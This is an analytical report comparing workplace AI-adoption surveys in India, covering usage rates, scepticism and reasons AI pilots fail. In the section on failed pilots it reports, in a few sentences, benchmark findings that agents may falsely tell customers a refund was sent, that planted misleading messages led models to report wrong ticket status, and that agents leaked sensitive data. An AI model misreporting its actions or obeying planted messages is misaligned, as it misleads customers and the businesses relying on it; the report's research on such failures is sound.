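An accountant in Pune who asks a chatbot to polish a few emails every Tuesday and Thursday is a regular user by BCG's definition, since twice a week is enough. ADP would probably include the accountant in its 80% but not in its 41%. If the accountant did this daily, the 41% would include them too, but they could still truthfully tell Salesforce that AI was not part of their core workflow, because they do the accounts without it.

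| Survey | What counts | Who answered | India | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | AI use at least two or three times a week | White-collar employees, mostly managers and leaders | 96% | 85% (nine Asia-Pacific markets) |
| ADP | AI use at least several times a week | Working adults | 80% | about 50% (36 markets) |
| ADP | AI use nearly every day | Working adults | 41% | 20% (36 markets) |
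| Microsoft | Advanced use, as Microsoft classifies it | Knowledge workers who use AI | 32% | 16% (global figure) |
| Salesforce | AI is part of core workflow | Desk workers with some familiarity with AI | 16% | 11% (global average) |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the threshold for AI use. In a single BCG survey, 82% of employees in Southeast Asia use AI regularly but only 19% use it for at least half of their daily tasks, according to Gadgets Magazine's *82 PERCENT OF SOUTHEAST ASIAN WORKERS USE AI REGULARLY* (2026). If the ratio were the same in India, where 96% use AI regularly, about 22% would use it for at least half of their tasks, which is not far from Salesforce's 16%.

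Salesforce let respondents decide what their core workflow was, so its 16% mixes how often people use AI with how much of their job they think depends on it. The two can differ, since an auditor might depend on AI at the end of each quarter and hardly use it in between.

Timing also accounts for some of the gap. ADP surveyed workers in the summer of 2025 and Salesforce did so the following winter, while BCG published its results in June 2026. Across BCG's markets, regular use among non-managers rose from 51% to 74% in one year, so a survey taken a few months later could easily show a figure several points higher.

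The threshold also affects how large India's lead can look. When the average is 85%, as in BCG's survey, even a country at 100% would be only 1.18 times the average. India's 96% is 1.13 times the average, a lead of 11 percentage points. In Salesforce's survey, the average is 11%, so India's 16% makes it "45% more likely" with a lead of only five points.

Outside India, the two rankings agree less well. Salesforce ranked Italy second of thirteen countries on core-workflow use and Australia joint ninth. Among non-managers in BCG's survey, Australia came third of fourteen markets, while Italy was among the lowest, with France and the United States. Italians may use AI less often but for more important work. With samples of around 120 people, the order of countries in the middle of the table may also be more or less random. The two surveys agree mainly that India is at the top and the United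 States near the bottom.

### From office staff to the whole workforce

These figures all describe people with jobs that suit AI, or at least people a survey firm can easily reach. Most Indian workers are in neither group. The government's Periodic Labour Force Survey for 2023–24 found that about 46% of workers were in agriculture and about 22% had regular salaried jobs. The salaried group only roughly matches desk workers, because it includes drivers, guards and factory hands and leaves out self-employed lawyers and accountants.

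To turn a rate among desk workers into a rate among all workers, let d be the share of workers with desk jobs, r the rate of AI use among them, and s the rate among everyone else. The rate for the whole workforce is then

d × r + (1 − d) × s

If 15% of Indian workers have desk jobs and nobody else has AI in their core workflow, Salesforce's 16% of surveyed desk workers equates to 2.4% of all workers (0.15 × 0.16). The share would be 1.6% if desk jobs made up 10% of the workforce, and 3.2% if they made up 20%. These estimates would be slightly lower if they accounted for the desk workers Salesforce screened out because they were unfamiliar with AI.

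BCG's 96% likewise falls to 14.4% of all workers if nobody outside desk jobs uses AI. That assumption is too strict, because many workers outside desk jobs have smartphones. If one in ten of them used AI regularly at work, the total would be about 23%.

By the same calculation, India could have the world's highest rate of AI use among office workers and still have a smaller share of its whole workforce using AI than a country at the bottom of BCG's chart. The lowest rate of regular use among non-managers in any of BCG's fourteen markets was 62%. In a country with that rate and half its workers in desk jobs, regular users would make up at least 31% of the workforce.

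India also does not lead in Microsoft's estimates of AI use among all working-age people, employed or not. It ranked 63rd of 147 countries in the second half of 2025, according to BOOM's *India Stands 63rd Among 147 Countries In AI Adoption*. The United Arab Emirates came first, at 64.0%. The world average was 16.3%, and the average for the Global South, broadly the poorer countries, was 14.1%. By the first quarter of 2026, the world average had risen to 17.8% and the Emirates' figure to 70.1%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

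India can rank 63rd and still have a very large number of users, because it has nearly a billion people of working age and each percentage point is almost ten million people. The rank is much harder to reconcile with ADP's 80%, if that figure is meant to describe Indian workers in general. More than half of working-age Indians have jobs, so if 80% of those workers used AI several times a week, at least 40% of the working-age population would be users. Microsoft counted only 26 economies above 30% in early 2026, and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3%. With a share of at least 40%, India would have been near the top of the table a few months earlier, rather than 63rd.

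Part of the mismatch could come from what Microsoft leaves out. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimates cover selected AI websites and apps, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and exclude AI features built into other software. An employee who uses AI only inside a word processor or a company's customer database would not count. But built-in features mostly reach office workers, and India has too few of them to explain a gap this wide. ADP calls its respondents a random sample stratified by age and gender, but they must have been much more connected than the average Indian worker, as respondents to online surveys in India usually are.

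Whether India leads depends heavily on which Indians are counted. AI use is very high by international standards among those who work in offices or answer surveys online, but unremarkable among all Indians of working age.

### The missing Saudi figure

Salesforce dropped Saudi Arabia from the study without giving a reason and has never published a core-workflow share for it, so outsiders cannot fully check the company's claim that India ranks first.

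Saudi Arabia is a plausible rival. It belongs to the group of Gulf countries that came second to India in BCG's 2025 survey and within two points of India in the 2026 survey. It also had the fewest AI sceptics of any country in Salesforce's study. However, Salesforce's Saudi release described making AI a core part of work as something still to be achieved, which suggests that the Saudi figure was unimpressive. This is weak evidence, because even in India five in six respondents did not call AI part of their core workflow.

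The published averages allow a rough estimate of the Saudi share. The global figure for sceptics fits a simple mean of fourteen countries better than a mean of thirteen, so this estimate assumes Salesforce calculated all three global averages from fourteen. The thirteen known core-workflow shares total 139. For the mean of fourteen countries to round to 11%, the total must lie between 147 and 161, which puts the Saudi share between 8% and 22%. India's 16% is near the middle of that range.

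For unsuccessful pilots, the thirteen known shares add up to 365. For the mean of all fourteen countries to round to 28%, the total must be between 385 and 399, which puts the Saudi share between 20% and 34%. Rounding in the national figures could shift either end by a couple of points, but India's 38% would probably still be the highest. If the assumption about the averages is right, Saudi Arabia could outrank India for AI use but probably not for unsuccessful pilots.

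### What the agreement between surveys is worth

Four organisations each ranked India first among the countries they compared. If the countries were really the same and chance alone decided the order, the probability of India coming first would be 1 in 36 in ADP's comparison, 1 in 14 in BCG's, 1 in 13 in Salesforce's and 1 in 10 in Microsoft's. The probability of it coming first in all four would be about 1 in 65,000. Sampling error can't explain India coming first in all four, though it could easily explain Salesforce's result alone.

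Agreement among the surveys does much less to rule out errors they share, because adding surveys, like adding respondents, reduces random error but not shared bias.

Sampling is a likely source of shared bias, since online surveys miss more of the population in India than in northern Europe.

The way people answer surveys may also affect India's figures. Indian respondents gave BCG very high figures even on questions that weren't about how often they used AI. IANS's *70 pc Indian AI users save a full workday weekly* (2026) reports that 96% said AI had changed the skills expected of them, compared with 72% globally (the share who use AI regularly is also 96%, by coincidence). Among non-managers, 88% said they enjoyed work more since adopting AI, compared with 57% across all fourteen markets, and 86% thought AI agents could do at least half their job within three years, compared with 52%. Indian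 employees also reported saving 15 hours a week, nearly two working days, while the Asia-Pacific average was 9.4 hours.

Indian workers may have given these answers because they use AI more or because they tend to answer surveys about AI enthusiastically, and it isn't possible to tell which from BCG's figures. Salesforce's Indian respondents were less uniformly positive. In its 2026 findings, 38% reported an unsuccessful AI pilot, the highest share in the survey, and about half called themselves sceptics.

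Overstatement would have to be very common to account for the whole lead. In ADP's survey, 80% of Indian respondents reported using AI several times a week, compared with 50% overall. For India's true figure to be 50%, more than a third of those Indians would have to be exaggerating, while nobody elsewhere was. More likely, exaggeration and unusual samples inflate a real difference.

The organisations' interests overlap too. Salesforce and Microsoft sell AI products, BCG sells advice on using them, and ADP sells software and services to employers. All four write separate press releases for each country, and local offices naturally pick the most flattering comparison. Microsoft placed Indonesia "at the forefront" with 33%, and ADP's Chinese release led with how far China exceeded the global average. This affects which results reach the newspapers more than the rankings themselves, since India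 would have come first in ADP's data whatever the headline.

Together, the surveys make it very likely that India is among the leading countries for AI use by office workers who are online. The evidence that India ranks first is much weaker, and its closest competitor depends on which countries each survey covers. Nigeria is two points behind India in ADP's survey, the Gulf states are two points behind in BCG's, and Indonesia is one point ahead on Microsoft's measure. In Salesforce's survey, the closest known competitor is Italy, whose result differs from India's by one respondent, but Saudi Arabia's result is unknown.

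## Why do half of these Indian workers call themselves AI sceptics?

When Salesforce offered desk workers the labels "skeptic" and "advocate", 49% of Indians chose "skeptic", compared with 37% across all the surveyed countries. This is odd, because Indians usually rank among the most trusting people in global surveys about AI. In its American story, Salesforce cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which India exceeded 80% on both trust in AI and consistent use of it, while the United States was at about 50% on both.

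When Salesforce first published that story in May, it listed India with Saudi Arabia and Mexico as examples of optimistic developing countries. The chart in the same story showed India's share of sceptics 12 points above the global average. The revised text mentions only Mexico.

### Where the 80% comes from

Salesforce cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and then "a KPMG study". Both citations lead to the same University of Melbourne survey, although Salesforce presents the second as helping to explain the first. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund. The Index's chapter on public opinion compiles other organisations' surveys and takes its figures for trust in AI at work from this one.

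The Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked those with jobs how willing they were to trust AI for work, either by relying on its output or by giving it the information it needed. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with a neutral midpoint. In India, 81% chose one of the three willing answers, tied with Nigeria for the highest share. The average across all countries was 53%.

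That 81% includes people who were only "somewhat willing". The average Indian answer was 5.4 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat willing" and 6 "willing". Salesforce also counts people as "consistent" users if they intentionally used AI at work as rarely as every few months.

Stanford HAI warns that online surveys like this one can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that age and education did not explain the differences between countries.

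The same chapter of the Index also contains a less encouraging finding about India, which Salesforce does not mention. The polling firm Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether AI products made them nervous. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who agreed rose by 14 points, more than in any other country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only two.

### India against the pattern

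Salesforce notes that countries with more sceptics were slightly less likely to have adopted AI as a core part of work. Across the thirteen countries, the correlation between the share of sceptics and the share with AI as a core part of work is about −0.39, on a scale from −1 (one figure always falls as the other rises, along a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (both always rise together, along a straight line). If the two shares were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur by chance about one time in five.

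India weakens the relationship. Without it, the correlation is −0.60, and the straight line that best fits the other twelve countries is

sceptics (%) = 59.2 − 2.13 × core-workflow share (%)

The line predicts about 25% sceptics for a country where 16% of workers have AI in their core workflow. India has 49%, which is 24 points more. Singapore has the next largest gap, with 17 points fewer sceptics than predicted.

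A country can score high on both heavy AI use and scepticism without many people being both heavy users and sceptics. Of the 120 Indian respondents, about 19 had AI in their core workflow and about 59 were sceptics. Even if all 19 were sceptics, the other 40 sceptics would not have AI in their core workflow. Most Indian sceptics in this survey therefore used AI less heavily, or hardly at all.

### Does experience make workers more critical?

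In its India release, Salesforce suggests that greater exposure to AI is raising workers' expectations of relevance, trust and usability. This is plausible, because someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen it invent a figure or misread a contract, and may have become harder to impress. If this explains the Indian result, scepticism should be more common among people who use AI often and those whose employers have had an unsuccessful pilot.

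Unsuccessful pilots alone can't account for the 12-point gap in AI scepticism between India and the global average. The share of workers who report an unsuccessful pilot is 10 points higher in India (38% against 28%). If having had one made workers everywhere 30 percentage points more likely to be sceptics, this would raise India's share of sceptics by only three points relative to the average. Even if every worker with an unsuccessful pilot were a sceptic and nobody else was, the difference would be 10 points.

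The other countries don't fit the explanation well either. In Mexico and Japan, 36% and 34% of workers reported an unsuccessful pilot, just behind India, but only 26% and 20% called themselves sceptics. Across all thirteen countries, the correlation between unsuccessful pilots and scepticism is about −0.35, so countries with more failures tend to have fewer sceptics. Salesforce blamed low adoption in Singapore on workers' disappointment with poor pilots, but just 29% of workers there called themselves sceptics.

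Salesforce has published one result for individuals, which is better evidence than national averages. Among the 500 or so workers worldwide who use AI as a consistent or core part of their work, 76% are advocates. If the other 24% are sceptics, then roughly 44% of the remaining thousand or so respondents must be sceptics to produce the global average of 37%. Regular users are therefore much less sceptical than everyone else. This does not prove that using AI makes people like it, since part of the reason is surely that enthusiasts are more likely to take up AI. But if experience usually made people critical, the difference would probably be smaller or reversed.

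Gillespie and colleagues also found that employees who used AI more often trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.46. But in the 17 countries they surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 as use spread, and in India it fell from 5.7 to 5.4. They think employees probably became more realistic after seeing errors and invented answers.

However, their own country figures suggest that greater use did not lower trust. In the United States, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, the largest increase among the 17 countries, and trust rose slightly. In Japan, use rose by only two points and trust fell the most. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the rise in use and the change in trust is about +0.75. This comparison may apply a little less well to India, where 89% already used AI at work in 2022. That share could hardly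 rise further, but people could still use AI more often and run into more of its mistakes.

Across its 36 markets, ADP found that people who use AI daily are four times as likely as non-users to say they feel less productive. This does not necessarily support Salesforce's explanation, because these workers are doubting themselves rather than the AI. ADP attributes the doubt to AI taking over routine tasks, which makes people's own contributions harder to measure. A worker could feel this way because the AI is very good. Daily users were also less likely to report negative stress (11% against 23%), and they felt more secure in their jobs than less frequent users did.

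### A choice between two labels

A worker can trust AI and still be sceptical of it. An auditor may use an AI tool every day to find odd transactions, trust it to find most of them, and still want proof before letting it approve anything. If asked to choose between "skeptic" and "advocate", the auditor could reasonably choose "skeptic", because an advocate promotes AI to others. Salesforce has not said whether respondents could choose neither. If they couldn't, the 49% also includes people with no strong view who found "advocate" the worse fit.

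If the Melbourne and Salesforce figures came from the same group of people, with 81% trusting AI and 49% sceptical of it, at least 30% would have to be both, like this auditor (81 + 49 − 100 = 30). That would be about three in five of the sceptics.

Many Indians both trust AI and worry about it. The India summary of University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 76% of Indian adults were willing to trust AI and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes from it. Both figures come from the same sample, so at least 54% were both trusting and concerned. Among employees, 73% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 81% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

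The sceptic question does not seem to measure distrust, because countries with low trust don't consistently have more sceptics. Across Salesforce's thirteen countries, the correlation between the share of sceptics and the Melbourne team's average trust score for the public is +0.13, when it should be strongly negative if the question measured distrust. In Japan, the clearest case, only 31% of employees trusted AI at work, the lowest share among the Melbourne survey's 47 countries, yet Japan also has the smallest share of sceptics among Salesforce's thirteen, at 20%. The two surveys questioned different kinds of people about a year apart, but that is unlikely to explain why the least trusting country is also the least sceptical.

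The form of the question may matter more in India than elsewhere if Indian workers are more inclined to give positive answers. That habit would raise the figures for trust, but also those for mistakes and misuse, and Indian employees in the Melbourne survey were above average on all three. 70% said they had used AI at work in inappropriate ways, compared with 47% across all countries. A choice between two labels gives people nothing to agree with, so it may reveal doubts that don't show up on a scale of willingness. However, Indians were about as likely as people elsewhere to say they were concerned about negative outcomes, and a habit of agreeing should have raised that figure too.

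None of this directly explains why India has more sceptics than Mexico or Japan, where Salesforce asked the same question, but language might. In English, "skeptic" can be almost a compliment, suggesting someone who thinks for themselves, and a translation may sound more hostile. The average share of sceptics is 45% in the six countries where most respondents probably answered in English (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Singapore and India) and 32% in the other seven. India's 49% is not unusual in the first group. This is only a guess, because Salesforce has not published the languages it used, and France (53% sceptics) and Singapore (29%) don't fit the pattern. Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians also trust AI less than Indians do, so they may have other reasons for calling themselves sceptics.

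### Who answered

The result might also depend on which 120 Indians YouGov questioned. Allowing for sampling error, the 49% could be anywhere from about 40% to 58%, so the true share could be close to the global 37%. But sampling error can't explain the difference from the Melbourne figures. If the only sceptics were the 19% of Indian employees who did not say they trusted AI, a random sample of 120 would include about 23 sceptics, and almost never 59.

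An unusual mix of jobs in the sample could have a larger effect. Suppose that 65% of Indian software staff are sceptics, perhaps because they know the tools' faults or fear for their jobs, and that 33% of other desk workers are. If half the sample worked in software, 49% of it would be sceptics. But if software staff were only a fifth of Indian desk workers, the true share would be about 39%, and the skewed sample would explain most of the puzzle. Salesforce says that its sample is representative across industries, which makes such a large skew less likely, but it has not published the mix.

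The known differences between the two samples make the result harder to explain. Salesforce excluded people with no familiarity with AI, and Gillespie and colleagues found that people who know more about AI tend to trust it more. Surveying only desk workers should not have changed much, since the Melbourne sample in India was already mostly graduates.

### The data that would separate these explanations

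Salesforce could test its explanation by publishing the share of sceptics among respondents with and without an unsuccessful pilot. If bad experiences create sceptics, the share should be clearly higher in the first group. The Indian sample is small, with about 46 people in the first group and 74 in the second, so the difference would have to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. In the full sample of 1,500, five or six points would be enough. Even a clear difference could mean that sceptics are quicker to call a pilot unsuccessful, so a better test would ask the same workers for their views before and after a pilot.

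To test whether the labels explain the discrepancy, a survey would have to ask the same people to choose between "skeptic" and "advocate" and to rate their willingness to trust AI on the Melbourne scale. If the labels do explain it, most Indian sceptics will say they are willing to trust AI at work. Offering half of the respondents a "neither" option would show how many chose "skeptic" only because they had to pick a label. Randomly assigning Indians who speak both Hindi and English to get the question in one language or the other would test the effect of the word itself.

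If the result is due to which workers were sampled, the share of sceptics should differ widely between Indian industries or cities, and a new sample with a different mix should give a different total. Salesforce could make a rough comparison using the answers it already has, but the groups would be so small that only very large differences would stand out.

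## Why did the pilots fail, according to the workers?

Salesforce reports that 34% of Indian workers whose AI tools or pilots had been unsuccessful said the results lacked business context, compared with 22% across all the surveyed countries. Four other reasons were almost as common.

| Reason given in India | Share | People, if 46 answered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results lacked business context | 34% | 16 | 22–48% |
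| Could not tailor the AI to their role or tasks | 31% | 14 | 20–45% |
| Generic outputs | 31% | 14 | 20–45% |
| Too little training | 29% | 13 | 18–43% |
| Too many different tools | 28% | 13 | 17–42% |

If only the 46 or so Indian workers who reported an unsuccessful pilot answered this question, the first reason leads the fifth by only three people, and another sample could easily rank the five differently. The global figure for business context, 22%, is at the very bottom of the interval for the Indian figure. Indian workers probably complain about it more than workers elsewhere, but 16 people are too few to be sure.

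The group may be larger than 46, since a worker could be disappointed by a tool that nobody had piloted. Each person in a group of 46 counts for 2.2 points, so an unweighted count could not produce both 28% and 29%. The smallest group that could produce all the published shares is 58, with counts of 20, 18, 17 and 16 people. Weighting could also explain the percentages, and a base of 58 would narrow the interval for business context only slightly, to 24–47%.

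The five shares add up to 153%, so workers could choose more than one reason. Even so, about two in three did not choose business context.

### What a refund question requires

Suppose a customer of an online shop in Jaipur writes, "I returned the kettle on 3 November. Where is my refund?" A support worker pastes the message into a general chatbot.

The chatbot's model has learned a lot about business from its training text, including how refunds work, what shops usually promise and how to write a polite apology. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models earned 82% to 88% of the marks on 615 open-ended questions about business cases, although far fewer of their answers met every requirement. But the training text contains nothing about this kettle, so the model can't determine whether the warehouse received it, how the customer paid or whether the shop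 gives only store credit for sale items. It can produce a made-up answer, or it can reply that refunds usually take five to seven working days, which is true of many shops but doesn't help the customer.

The shop can supply some of the missing information through retrieval. Software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, here the returns policy, and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. The search can miss the right page or find one that no longer applies. In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test from the procedures of a large payments company. They point out that different teams maintain such documents and update them at different times, so old guidance stays available alongside current rules. Always choosing the newest page doesn't solve this, because an expired insurance policy may still cover an accident that happened while it was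 in force.

Salesforce has had this problem itself. According to Fortune's *One of the most common reasons that AI products fail?*, a Salesforce team investigating trouble with one of the company's AI agents found contradictory help articles on the company's website.

The returns policy doesn't contain the kettle's location, so the AI needs connectors, which let it look up records in the order, warehouse and payment systems. It may then find the wrong customer's record or conflicting records in two systems. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models on Era, a commercial product that simulates a company's business systems. When they planted misleading messages in the simulated company's chat, 16 of the models reported the wrong status for a support ticket, in 47 of 57 runs.

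Permissions determine which records the AI can read and what it can do. With too little access, the assistant can't look up the payment and falls back on "five to seven working days", while with too much it may give one customer another customer's address. In Sadon and colleagues' test, sensitive data went to the wrong audience in 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by Salesforce's research division, found that models almost never refused requests for confidential information. On one set of customer-facing tasks, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse such requests raised its refusal rate from 0.4% to 24%, but the share of ordinary work it completed fell from 39% to 33%.

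The shop can also store instructions for the AI to read whenever a refund request comes in, such as to check the warehouse scan before promising anything and to ask a supervisor about refunds above 10,000 rupees. These instructions can be wrong or out of date, and the AI may not open them.

Finally, someone has to send the refund. An agent with access to the payment system can do this, but it may tell the customer it has sent the refund when it hasn't. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) designed the test in *CRM-Agent-Bench* partly to catch this kind of failure, which checking only the agent's reply would miss.

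### One fault with three names

The support worker who got "five to seven working days" could describe the problem in at least three ways. The answer lacked business context because it ignored the shop's records, and it was generic because any shop could have sent it. The worker might also say the tool could not be tailored to the job because nobody had connected it to the systems that support staff use.

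These three complaints overlap enough that counting them as separate problems could be misleading, though they don't always have the same cause. An AI with access to every company record can still write bland prose, and an assistant that handles refunds well may be useless to the accounts department.

The shares for these three reasons add up to 96%. If nobody chose more than one, nearly every Indian worker in this group blamed something like generic AI, and Salesforce's conclusion that Indian workers are rejecting "generic AI" is well supported. If the same people chose all three, only about a third did, and the support is weak. Salesforce has the individual answers and could publish the true share.

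### Does company information improve the results?

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *τ-Knowledge*. They invented a bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures, then gave AI agents 97 customer-service tasks, such as helping someone who had lost a wallet full of bank cards. The average task required about 19 documents and 10 actions.

Without the documents, the agents completed about 2% of the tasks. When they could search the documents, the average rose to 17% to 19%, depending on the search method. When the researchers gave them exactly the documents each task required, it rose to 32%.

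Company information made a very large difference, but agents with all the right documents still failed about two times in three. In one task, a customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejected requests for a higher limit while a dispute was open, so the agent had to deal with the dispute first. Many agents instead took the requests in the order the customer made them. More information was not always better. When the researchers gave models all 698 documents at once, the best completed only about 12% of the tasks.

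Newer models do better on this banking test. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, about twice the best score Shi and colleagues recorded for an agent that had to search.

Stored instructions also help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without instructions that experts had written for that kind of work. The instructions raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 40.5% to 53.0% on office tasks. But they had to come from someone who understood the work. In the three set-ups where agents wrote their own instructions first, success fell by 8 to 12 points.

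Zhang and Long (2026) audited the code behind this benchmark in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and confirmed that the overall gain was real. However, they found that grading in three tasks depended on a rule or definition that appeared only in the instructions. One task asked agents to identify floods without defining a flood. They calculated that excluding these three tasks reduced the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

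That is a flaw in a benchmark, but it is also fairly realistic, because a new employee in an office has to learn many rules that nobody includes in a request. On those three tasks, the instructions raised the average score from 4.5% to 73%. This may be the closest match to what the Indian workers meant by business context.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *StarHarness* (2026), an automated search for better ways of running GPT-5.4 raised its success on 103 enterprise tasks from 23.3% to 43.7%. This supports one part of Salesforce's argument, that a good general model isn't enough.

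### Failures with the right facts to hand

Connected agents still make many mistakes. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four recent models on 50 banking tasks, giving each model eight attempts at every task. The models fully completed the task in 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task.

One task was a larger version of the kettle problem. Agents had to credit a business customer for two returns and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, they subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Most of these errors left the customer $344.20 short. Across the single-turn tasks, in which the user sent no further messages, agents reached the right decision 574 times but failed to carry out all the required actions in 173 of those cases.

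Agents are also inconsistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 507 workflows from retail, hospitality and other businesses. The model completed 66.5% of them on a single attempt, but only 47.5% on every one of 20 attempts. A support worker might therefore see a refund go through correctly on Monday and the same kind of request go wrong on Thursday, even with the same data connected.

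The Indian workers were mostly judging 2025 tools, which used weaker models. CRMArena-Pro, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2025, tested agents that could search a simulated Salesforce database with tens of thousands of records. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the user gave all the details at once, and about 35% when the agent had to ask for some of them. The researchers examined 20 of one leading model's failures and found that in nine, it had not gathered all the information it needed.

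Banerjee and colleagues, also at Salesforce, published tests in December 2026 in which sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of 555 tasks. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

Some of the failures that Indian workers blamed on missing context may therefore have come from models that had the context but used it badly. A worker who sees only a poor answer can't tell which happened. If weak models caused much of the problem, newer ones would fix some of it without any change to the company's data.

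### Would training have helped?

Too little training was the fourth reason, cited by 29%. Poor training is probably more common than that, since only 42% of Indian employees told BCG that theirs was sufficient. It could also explain some of the other complaints. For example, a support worker may well call a general-purpose chatbot generic if they never learned that they can get a specific answer by pasting in the order record and the returns policy, where the employer allows it.

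In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found evidence that this skill matters. They randomly assigned participants, who stood in for early-career office workers, to study a technical subject with either traditional materials or an AI model. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

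Anand and Idan recommend short courses in these skills, but the study randomly assigned people to AI or traditional materials, not to a course. People who were already good at working with AI may also have been more careful or more motivated, so training might not give others the same advantage. An employer could test this by training a random half of the staff before a pilot and comparing the two halves' results.

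### The same advice in two surveys

Salesforce sells much of what Indian employers would need to follow its advice about connected, personalised agents. Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue into two categories, one named after Agentforce and the other after Data 360, the platform that supplies its agents with data. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) put the two products' combined recurring revenue at nearly $3.9 billion a year. Salesforce has also bought Informatica, a data-management company that contributed $470 million of Salesforce's $11.6 billion revenue in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

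Salesforce had already drawn a similar conclusion from an American survey, which it published in January 2026. YouGov questioned 1,207 adults in early December 2025, 517 of whom had jobs. Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates* reports that 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or work context. The article ends with links to pages about Agentforce and about how Salesforce and Informatica provide context for AI.

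The 76% figure supports Salesforce's argument less than it appears to. It describes the tools workers prefer, so the lack of company data did not deter them. In the same article, a Salesforce executive says that AI disconnected from a company's systems "never earns sustained use", which is hard to reconcile with three-quarters of workers preferring tools without such access.

American workers in the thirteen-country survey gave generic outputs, insufficient training and low trust in outputs as their three main reasons for an unsuccessful tool or pilot, according to Salesforce. A lack of business context wasn't among them either, though they may have chosen "generic outputs" to describe the same fault that Indians called a lack of context.

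Low trust is not among the five reasons in the India release, so respondents evidently had more than five answers to choose from. Salesforce's releases don't include the full list. If the list left out cost, security or a weak business case, workers could not have chosen them.

### What workers may not see

Many workers would not have known if security or cost was the reason a pilot failed. The support worker in Jaipur sees an answer that ignores the order record. The head of IT may know that the company's lawyers refused to let the AI read customer data, or that a connector would have cost more than the time it saved was worth. In either case, the worker would report a lack of context, but the underlying problem would be security or cost, which a tool with better connectors would not necessarily solve.

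None of the workers' five reasons concerns governance, but it came up in another Salesforce survey. For its *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders*, Salesforce surveyed people in 20 countries in May 2026 who all had a say in buying AI agents. Among those whose AI projects had slowed, stalled or failed, 38% (coincidentally the same as the Indian figure for unsuccessful pilots) said they would put stronger governance in place, including rules for when an agent must hand over to a person.

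The same study only partly supports the idea that missing data keeps pilots from succeeding. Salesforce found that data readiness did not differ between organisations that had deployed agents and those that had not. Only 31% of those with agents in full use had completely unified their data first. Preparation did seem to speed up returns, however. Organisations that brought the relevant data together before deployment reported a meaningful return after 7.3 months, compared with 8.8 months for those that fixed their data later.

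### Do others blame the same things?

Other software companies also say that AI needs closer links to company systems. *AI adoption gap in Indian enterprises* (30 July 2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reports on a survey by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. In the survey, 89% of Indian employees said AI had improved their daily work, but only 32% said their organisation had embedded it deeply in its core systems. More than a third lost over seven hours a week moving information between systems.

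These figures fit Salesforce's explanation, since an AI outside the core systems usually can't access the data in them. But they describe how companies have set up their AI, not why pilots failed, and ANI doesn't give the sample size. Workday's agreement with Salesforce about the problem also partly reflects what both companies sell. Futurum's *Agentic AI's Real Test Is Process Redesign* (2026) lists them among the companies that now build AI agents into their main products, along with Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow.

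Buyers have less reason to favour this explanation. In the first half of 2026, Futurum, a technology research firm, surveyed people who make decisions about AI platforms. Organisations that considered themselves behind their competitors were 13.1 percentage points more likely than those that considered themselves ahead to name integration with older systems as a barrier. Those ahead were more likely to worry about agents' reliability. Similarly, agents in the banking tests did much better with the right documents but still made many mistakes in using them.

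Missing context is therefore a plausible cause of many failed pilots, in India and elsewhere. It is much less certain that it is the main cause, because the best evidence from an organisation that doesn't sell AI suggests a different problem. TechSpot reports that in Gallup's 2025 survey of American employees, the most common challenge with AI at work was the lack of a clear use case or value. Only 16% of those who used AI strongly agreed that the tools their employer provided were useful.

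Gallup did not ask about failed pilots, and American offices may differ from Indian ones. But the same problem could easily arise in Jaipur. If the shop gets only three refund questions a day, connecting its assistant to all its systems could still save almost no time.

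## Do countries with more failed pilots use AI more?

Indian workers reported both the most unsuccessful AI pilots and the most AI use in core workflows. Salesforce treated this as part of a wider pattern in its American story in May, suggesting that American workers may not be "failing enough", while those in the countries with the most AI use "tried, tried again, and got it right".

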